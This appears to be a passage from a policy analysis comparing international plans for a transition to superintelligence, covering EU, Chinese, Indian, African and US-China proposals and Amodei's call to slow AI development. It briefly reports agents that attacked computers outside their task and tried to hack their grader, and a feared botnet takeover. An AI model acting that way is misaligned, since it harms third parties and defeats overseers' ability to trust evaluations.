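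Governments would control the institution through a board of national representatives. Votes could depend partly on how much each country had paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Two expert boards would advise it, one on the mission and one on when to scale up and release models. Companies could advise but not vote. The founding members would be the EU countries, their close economic partners, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later as partial members would not see the most sensitive work.

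For a transition plan, the most useful part of the proposal is its rules for releasing models. If the institution trained a series of models that knew more and more biology, it would publish the weights of the early ones. Once a model could give serious help to someone making a pathogen, only vetted companies could license the weights. If a later model were an extreme security risk, the institution would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own servers. The rules set out the order of the stages and what triggers each change, although the proposal leaves the exact thresholds to a later safety framework. None of the three stages would stop the institution from training a stronger model.

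The proposal also calls for a plan for changing the institution's own governance. The plan would specify which AI capabilities should lead to more vetting of staff, tighter security or more central control, so that nobody had to invent these measures in a crisis. The paper acknowledges that current safety methods may fail on much stronger systems, and cites OpenAI's admission of this, but its chapters on mission, research, governance and funding never discuss superintelligence. The proposal is what Turchin calls a local solution, because it includes no means of checking other developers and relies instead on the hope that a good example will start a "race to the top".

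Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of a CERN for AI at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. They recommend setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which governments and companies share the costs of research. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. However, EU auditors reported that it had recruited only 21 additional people in 2023, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame similar bodies' hiring rules partly on restrictions those bodies imposed on themselves, and say a CERN for AI must not repeat them.

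### What the European Union has funded

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced public support for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. She compared them to a CERN for AI, according to Forsal's *W Unii powstaną cztery gigafabryki AI. Jest zapowiedź KE*. The comparison is loose, because a gigafactory rents out computing time, whereas CERN has a scientific mission that its members share. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes this complaint and calls for a single pan-European research centre instead.

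The Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories from 30 July to 12 November 2026. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and expect another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Much of the public money is not yet certain. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says the Commission had so far allocated €1 billion and expected another €4 billion from the next long-term EU budget, which governments are still negotiating.

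If all seven centres go ahead, they would hold between 220,000 and 600,000 specialised chips, based on Antena 3's size ranges, which would be a large increase for Europe. But the Commission expects to choose the winners around the start of 2027, and the winners will then have 18 months to begin operating. Some centres may therefore not open until the second half of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over AI research. The centres will also depend heavily on American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them.

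On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which more closely resembles the CERN proposal. It will be a non-profit laboratory, owned by a consortium of member states, that hires its own researchers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that it will study models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

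EFAI is much smaller than the institution that Petropoulos and colleagues designed. The French presidency values EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of their estimate, and part of this is computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. The founders want open science and new companies, but have not yet decided which results, models or weights anyone may reuse.

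Other European projects are smaller or narrower:

- The Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports.
- RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science, has €107 million, and a further €600 million will buy researchers time in the gigafactories, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*.
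- Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation is running a €125 million competition to create three European frontier laboratories (Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*).

Fear of losing access has driven much of this. In 2026 the American government abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, and The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that European capitals were particularly alarmed. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned of a "kill switch" that foreign suppliers could use to cut Europe off, to coerce or punish it. His concern differed from that of Zhang Jun, China's former UN ambassador, who had wanted people to be able to press a stop button on AI itself.

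Von der Leyen, like China's planners, wants existing AI to spread quickly. She said in November 2026 that innovation must reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not in years", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Her envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent. Days later, French President Emmanuel Macron told business leaders in Paris that Europe could win the AI race (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). The EU regulates AI through its AI Act, but its new funding is going mainly into catching up.

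### The Red Lines call

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories warn that AI could soon "far surpass human capabilities", though they do not use the word superintelligence. They ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are bans on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They want the agreement to include working rules and strong enforcement.

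More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Kokotajlo and Hendrycks both signed, even though their plans for superintelligence are very different. Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. More than 90 organisations have signed as well, including Zhipu, although it was late in publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

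So many could sign partly because the organisers do not endorse any particular red line. They give examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples restrict what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what the systems can do, such as copying themselves.

Two of these examples show how much the wording would matter. One would ban AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". Eddie Wu's self-improving systems might be legal under this rule if someone at Alibaba authorised them. The other would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. Taken literally, this could rule out any strong open-weights model, since nobody can recall the copies. Governments that want both this red line and open models would have to decide how strong a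 model must be before the rule applies.

The organisers expect enforcement to combine a treaty that sets common rules, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an independent technical body that checks compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. This plan covers verification better than WAICO's agreement does, but it doesn't address what happens if a country with a leading laboratory refuses to join. The organisers point out that smaller countries have concluded treaties, such as the one banning landmines, without the largest military powers. Such a treaty can establish a norm, but it would do little about a superintelligence built in a country that had stayed out.

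The organisers' timetable is also less ambitious than their main demand. The call asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the detailed steps end that year with a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Either would be a reasonable start, since the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the organisers' models, took more than a decade to negotiate. But neither would stop anyone from crossing a red line in the meantime.

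By July 2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than 20. They report that participants kept naming the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. France, which chairs the G7 group of wealthy democracies in 2026, has made AI safety a priority. This is progress towards agreeing on what to ban. The organisers had hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit's declaration contained none.

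### The Vatican's objection

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. The note mentions superintelligence as a possibility that some researchers hope for and others fear, but it objects to the idea of intelligence behind it. It argues that researchers since Alan Turing have reduced intelligence to performing tasks, because they call a machine intelligent if its results match a person's. In Catholic teaching, human intelligence also involves having a body, living in relationships and seeking truth and God, so the note treats AI as a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it. This objection does not make a powerful system any safer, since a machine without a body or a soul could still break into a power grid, and the note itself warns that autonomous weapons could threaten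 humanity's survival. The argument has more force for life after the transition, because it gives a reason to value people even if machines outperform them at everything. In his January 2026 message for World Communications Day, Pope Leo XIV raised a related concern about systems that imitate human faces, voices and friendship.

### India's guidelines and the New Delhi declaration

The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They conclude that India does not yet need a separate AI law and recommend applying and amending existing laws. They also treat access to computing power and data as part of governance. By then India had assembled more than 38,000 processors that start-ups and researchers could rent at subsidised rates, and had set up a platform for sharing datasets. The pool of processors is about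 the size of one of the smaller European gigafactories.

The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, and they recommend human oversight, a national database of AI incidents and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute. They do not set a capability level at which a developer must stop. The omission is understandable because India's own models are well behind the frontier, but Indians also use the strongest American and Chinese models, and a database of incidents would record a failure only after it happened.

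India took the same priorities to the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. By the time the government published the summit's declaration, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. This was a diplomatic success, since the United States and Britain had both declined to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris.

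The declaration is voluntary. Its main proposal on access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, under which countries would make basic AI resources more widely available and support local innovation. Governments also backed a collection of successful AI applications that other countries could copy, and a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and tests for safer systems. On safety, they spoke of secure and trustworthy AI and of voluntary measures by industry, but they set no limits on dangerous models and made no plans for a loss of control.

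Leading AI companies promised in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili would help people who now get worse answers than English speakers. They could also make models somewhat safer by uncovering safeguards that work only in English.

The broad support and the weak commitments are probably related, since a declaration that makes no demands on the leading laboratories is easy for their governments to sign. The Red Lines campaign asks for much more, and many scientists have signed its call, but it has not produced a treaty.

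### The African Union and BRICS

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is written from the perspective of countries that mostly import AI. It calls for Africans to build the skills, datasets and computing capacity to use AI for their own development, especially in farming, health care and education. It also calls for systems that work in African languages. The risks it discusses include bias, job losses, disinformation and damage to African cultures, but it has no plan for the arrival of superintelligence.

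The strategy covers 2025 to 2030. Governments were to begin with national strategies, institutions and fundraising, and carry out the main projects later. The African Union cannot force its members to do any of this. Some have acted anyway, including Kenya, which launched a national strategy in March 2025. The following month, African governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted a declaration proposing an Africa AI Council and a US$60 billion Africa AI Fund.

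The proposed fund is roughly one and a half times the estimated cost of a European CERN for AI, though Africa has far less money than Europe. The figure is a fundraising target, which its backers hoped to meet from public, private and charitable sources. The need is real, because processors are expensive relative to African incomes, as Zeng Yi's World Internet Conference group reported. Renting capacity abroad would be cheaper at first, but it would expose African users to the same kill switch that worries Barrot.

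In their July 2025 statement on AI governance, issued in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders focused more on rules than on the technology itself. They called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have a real say. They defended each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws, and they supported open-source cooperation and wider access to technology. Several members have since joined WAICO, which gives them a vote in that organisation but no vote over the American laboratories.

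### Capacity, rules or a seat

All these governments invoke sovereignty, but they lack different things. The EU already has its own rules and a strong voice in international talks. Von der Leyen and Barrot want European models, chips and data centres that nobody abroad can switch off. India also wants more capacity, though it relies more on sharing scarce computers at home, and it wants to keep its freedom to write light rules. The BRICS leaders put most weight on the freedom to set their own rules and on a seat in international decisions. The African Union's members need capacity, freedom to set their own rules and a seat in those decisions.

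Each kind of sovereignty would affect a transition to superintelligence differently. More capacity would mean inspectors had to watch more places that could train a dangerous model, but it would also make it harder for one government or company to dominate the rest. Freedom to choose rules could give a state grounds to refuse those inspectors. A seat in decisions carries less of either risk, but only if the body can decide something that matters.

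None of these arrangements yet gives India or an African country a say in the decision that matters most, which is whether an American or Chinese company should build superintelligence at all. Members of a CERN for AI would vote on whether to release its models, and richer members might have more votes. Signatories of the New Delhi declaration can join voluntary projects. The Red Lines proposal comes closer, because countries would help to write bans that applied to every leading developer.

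## Beijing's answer to the September 2026 call for a slowdown

Unlike India or the African Union's members, China has laboratories close enough to the frontier to defeat an American slowdown by ignoring it. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He tried to account for China by asking for its cooperation, but he also asked Washington to keep it behind. The Chinese foreign ministry and a state newspaper attacked the essay within two days. By the end of the month, the two governments had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but not to slow its development.

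### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

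He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want developers to stop training models, only to leave enough time for safeguards and outside checks. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
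2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei models it on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles.

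He would not let the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, because he argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would then overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his explanation of why this would be a "grave danger": the Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

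Amodei wants Washington to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also calls for better security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Yet ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

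### Why he asks for both

Amodei treats the lead as time that the democracies can use to work on safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. If so, slowing down alone would give the democracies only about half of the shortest period Amodei hopes for. To get the rest, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

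In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation. If that is right, closing the loopholes would lengthen the democracies' lead, and they could then slow down for longer without Beijing's agreement.

American companies may lose less ground than Amodei fears, however. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and pick up ideas from published research. Without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, their Chinese rivals would start learning from it about six months later, and the gap might barely change. Limits on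 American computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

This supports Kokotajlo's view that Washington could regulate its own companies first. But it is an estimate that depends partly on China remaining short of chips, so it does not show that the controls are unnecessary.

Amodei also expects cooperation because some disasters would hurt everyone. In a CBS interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he said a treaty against AI-assisted bioterrorism was probably achievable because "even the Chinese don't want that". The Cold War offers some support, since the Soviet Union took part in the SALT talks even though Washington restricted technology exports to it throughout. But by then the two powers had roughly comparable arsenals, and SALT did not require Moscow to accept a lasting American lead.

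### The Chinese replies

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the official response on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. He did not say whether Amodei was right about the danger or whether developers should slow down.

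The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. It also argued that excluding China from innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", so the newspaper treated loss of control as a real danger even while attacking the essay.

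The charge of exclusion is only partly fair. Amodei's third step aims to bring China in, though companies in democracies might already have settled the standards by then. China Daily compared the arrangement to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also saw a commercial motive, but it wanted China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, which is closer to Amodei's position than its tone suggests.

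Two Chinese commentators also criticised Amodei in the Global Times. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, from a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called Amodei's language hostile and groundless. Anthropic stands to gain if its Chinese competitors fall behind, which is a good reason to examine Amodei's policies on China carefully, but it has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

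Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, takes powerful AI more seriously than these critics do. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes his 13 September blog post about living alongside superhuman systems. He specialises in kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped.

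Amodei might recognise that description of a race, but Liu draws a different conclusion from it. He fears a society in which a few companies keep the best AI and everyone else gets weak versions. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and compares Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The comparison is grotesque, yet several prominent Chinese outlets, including state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Someone who expects superhuman AI may still think Anthropic is a greater danger than open release.

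Chinese security officials are also worried about AI risks. Shortly before the essay appeared, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them, ABC News reports. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. The replies fit her account well, since they object mainly to Amodei's motives and his treatment of China.

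Amodei's contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones is also too weak for his argument. Shultz points out that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Amodei's main example of misaligned AI comes from OpenAI, an American company. He has some grounds for concern, since few of the Chinese developers in Concordia AI's survey had published risk evaluations, but this is a reason to ask for better testing in both countries.

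### The September summit

The two governments were already arguing about distillation. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after the essay, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

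Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. The channel was the newer part of the agreement. According to Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

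The two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and he applies the term to AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

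They also did not define an incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure by themselves. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A channel could help, but only if a government was willing to admit that it had lost control of something. Schaefer thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that the country would withhold information after a major AI incident.

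Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" because it leads China by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. That is about twice ChinaTalk's estimate. If Trump is right, Amodei's rule would allow the slowdown he refuses. The disagreement over the size of the lead also shows how hard that rule would be to apply. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead refers to, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers.

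### New chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. But on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is aimed at China but also affects Indonesia and Brazil, two founding members of WAICO. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the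 day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had made the same demand in July, but this time he made it to Trump, whose country would also have to help enforce it. The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

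That week Trump gave Beijing a clear sign that it was expected to stay behind. He told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Can a rival cooperate and stay behind?

In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing's difficulty is knowing what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier computing power.

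The two demands are compatible when an agreement does not affect who is ahead. China could ban AI-assisted bioweapons, report an escaped agent or compare safety tests without falling behind. Bill Bishop, who wrote the Sinocism proposal with OpenAI's Astra model, limits his agenda to such dangers, including nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Neither government would have to trust the other much or give up its technological plans.

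A speed limit is harder for Beijing to accept, because if both countries improved their models at the same capped rate, China would remain behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. By the same reasoning, an American lead could let the United States dominate China, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or disrupt American projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Beijing could see the long lead Amodei wants as a reason to act before that lead became permanent.

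Edemilson Paraná calls this a technological security dilemma in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. He argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. This cycle can produce an uncontrolled race even if neither side wants one.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that Beijing will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both countries. This is tougher on China than Amodei's plan in one way, but it also gives Beijing something to gain by signing. Amodei leaves less room for such a trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new hotline and again called for coordination with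 China "while also holding the line on export controls", but he kept the controls out of any bargain.

Chip shortages alone might not make China stop. The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute modeled a two-country race mathematically. The race can lead to "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before, but not when it has fewer chips.

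Some invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose China believes rushing ahead offers a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100 points and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that loses 200. The expected gain of 30 exceeds the expected loss of 20, so it rushes. If a chip shortage halves both chances, the figures fall to 15 and 10, and it still rushes. If China keeps its chips but comes to think the catastrophe would lose 400, the expected loss rises to 40, which exceeds the expected gain of 30, and it stops.

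Chip controls might still slow the rush enough for Amodei's purposes, but evidence about accidents would probably do more to change Beijing's mind. By the newspaper's count, his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

Even a deal that both governments wanted would need a way to measure self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles for SALT, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference if both countries admitted them. But Beijing has little reason to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories to enforce a deal that keeps China behind, and Trump said after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China either.

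## How complete these proposals are, and why complete ones are few

Neither Amodei nor his Chinese critics offered a complete transition plan. Of the 24 proposals in the table below, only Plan A has all seven elements. Among the 19 from outside English-speaking countries, Weibing Wang's comes closest, with four elements present and three partial.

"Yes" means the proposal includes the element, however doubtful its answer. "Part" means it answers only some of the question, or answers it only for AI that already exists. "No" means the element is absent. The first five rows are English-language plans, and the last column explains the closest calls.

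| Proposal | Timing | End state | Technical route | Who decides | Steps | Verification | Benefits | Closest call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Who decides: no rule for disputes over raising the ceiling |
| MIRI draft treaty | part | no | part | yes | yes | yes | no | Technical route: requires successful alignment research but offers no method |
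| A Narrow Path | part | part | part | yes | part | yes | no | End state: the last phase is mainly a research programme |
| Superintelligence Strategy | no | no | no | part | part | part | no | Verification: threatens sabotage, with no agreement to verify |
| Amodei's three steps | part | no | part | yes | part | part | no | Timing: dates a dangerous swarm, not superintelligence |
| China's international programme | no | part | part | part | no | no | part | Verification: countries would accept each other's safety tests, without inspections |
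| AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan | no | part | no | part | part | no | part | Steps: deadlines, but no finding that permits or stops a move |
| Chinese emergency planning (TC260, Zhang and colleagues) | no | no | part | part | part | part | no | Steps: thresholds trigger safeguards, but no rule for resuming release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | no | part | yes | no | part | part | no | Who decides: wants interests balanced but names no authority |
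| Alibaba (Wu) | no | part | no | part | part | no | part | Benefits: 100 processors each, with nobody to pay for them |
| Super co-alignment (Zeng and colleagues) | no | yes | yes | part | part | no | no | Technical route: a method, but no test for real empathy |
| World Internet Conference report | no | part | part | yes | part | yes | part | Verification: an emergency brake with no defined threshold |
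| Di Dongsheng | part | part | no | part | no | no | part | Timing: superintelligence may never arrive |
| Fudan report (Yang Qingfeng) | no | yes | part | part | part | no | no | Steps: a timetable for the contract, none for building the AI |
| Xue Lan | no | part | no | part | part | no | no | Steps: a limit on self-improvement, left undefined |
| Turchin and colleagues | no | part | part | part | no | part | no | End state: lists outcomes without choosing one |
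| Wang | part | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | part | Timing: borrows other people's dates for AGI |
| Yamakawa | no | yes | part | part | part | part | no | Benefits: a research question without an answer |
| CERN for AI | no | no | part | yes | part | no | no | Steps: stages for releasing models, none for stopping training |
| EU gigafactories and EFAI | no | no | no | part | no | no | no | Who decides: names owners, but nobody to set limits |
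| Red Lines call | no | no | no | part | part | part | no | Verification: an inspectorate, but no answer to a country that refuses to join |
| India's guidelines and the New Delhi declaration | no | no | part | part | no | no | part | Verification: a database that records incidents afterwards |
| African Union strategy | no | no | no | no | part | no | part | Steps: phases for adopting AI, not for a transition |
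| BRICS statement | no | no | no | part | no | no | part | Who decides: puts the UN at the centre but gives it no specific powers |

These scores are one reading of a hand-picked set of texts. Someone who gave no credit for rules about existing AI would change most of the governments' marks to "no". The search was mostly in English, so it undercounts proposals in other languages. The table omits texts that object to an idea without proposing a transition, such as the Vatican's note, and ideas for a single deal, such as Salib's.

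A single new document could erase the difference between one complete plan and none. The comparison is also uneven, because the English documents in the table were included for what they propose about powerful AI, while several of the others are industrial programmes. The American government's AI Action Plan, which Chorzempa likened to China's, is not a transition plan either. Every proposal here that covers most of the elements comes from a nonprofit, an individual or a group of scholars, so the scarcity seems to depend mainly on who writes such plans outside government.

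None of the 19 non-Anglophone proposals gives its own date for superintelligence, and only Wang and Di even partly address timing. But nine of the 19 at least partly address who should benefit, compared with one of the five English-language plans.

### Plans that outsiders cannot see

A complete plan may already exist in a government office, or in a language that few foreign researchers read. Chinese writers were discussing superintelligence by 2015. Logogram describes an article from that year by Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one, thought it might be able to improve itself repeatedly, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He also discussed the prospects for a world with artificial superintelligence.

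A prominent Chinese plan would probably not stay unknown abroad for long, because Chinese researchers publish a great deal in English and specialists follow Chinese debates closely. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 6,772 English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. In January 2026 the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot joined senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. A Chinese influencer account released a transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covered the discussion for English readers. A plan in Russian, Hindi or Portuguese might remain unknown abroad for a long time, since fewer people translate AI policy from those languages.

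Outsiders cannot rule out that a government has an internal plan, but Washington and the American laboratories may have internal plans too, so secrecy would explain the difference only if governments elsewhere hid more. The best test of the translation explanation would be for native speakers of several languages to search for plans in those languages, checking for the same seven elements. If they found nothing, the explanation would be much weaker.

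### Programmes instead of plans

China's planners spread their policies over many documents and revise them as they go, so anyone looking for a single comprehensive text would miss a plan divided among several.

The table allows a rough test of this idea. Together, the three rows for China's international programme, domestic plans and emergency planning cover six elements in part and none in full, and they omit timing. Publishing by sector therefore explains why no single Chinese document covers the whole subject, but even the combined documents contain no account of what happens when superintelligence arrives. The European rows are similar. Together, the CERN proposal, the gigafactories and the Red Lines call specify some authorities and some steps, but no date, end state or division of the benefits.

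A planner could answer that the programme is meant to be revised, and that officials can add superintelligence once it looks likely. Official texts can also understate what a state will do. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University writes in the DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan that Chinese clean energy plans have tended to "under promise, over deliver". However, exceeding a target for solar panels is easier than improvising a policy that has no target, agency or budget. The mid-term review around 2028 would be good evidence for the planner's answer if it added thresholds for halting AI development, and evidence against it if it only raised the adoption targets.

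### Who expects superintelligence soon?

The surveys that divide answers by region suggest that researchers outside the English-speaking world expect very capable AI sooner than their American and British colleagues do. The scarcity of plans is therefore probably not explained by researchers there seeing little reason to plan for superintelligence because they don't expect it.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first of these surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they asked 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, and 352 replied. The term meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is more demanding than the usual definition of AGI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it an even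 chance of arriving within 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America within 74. The medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

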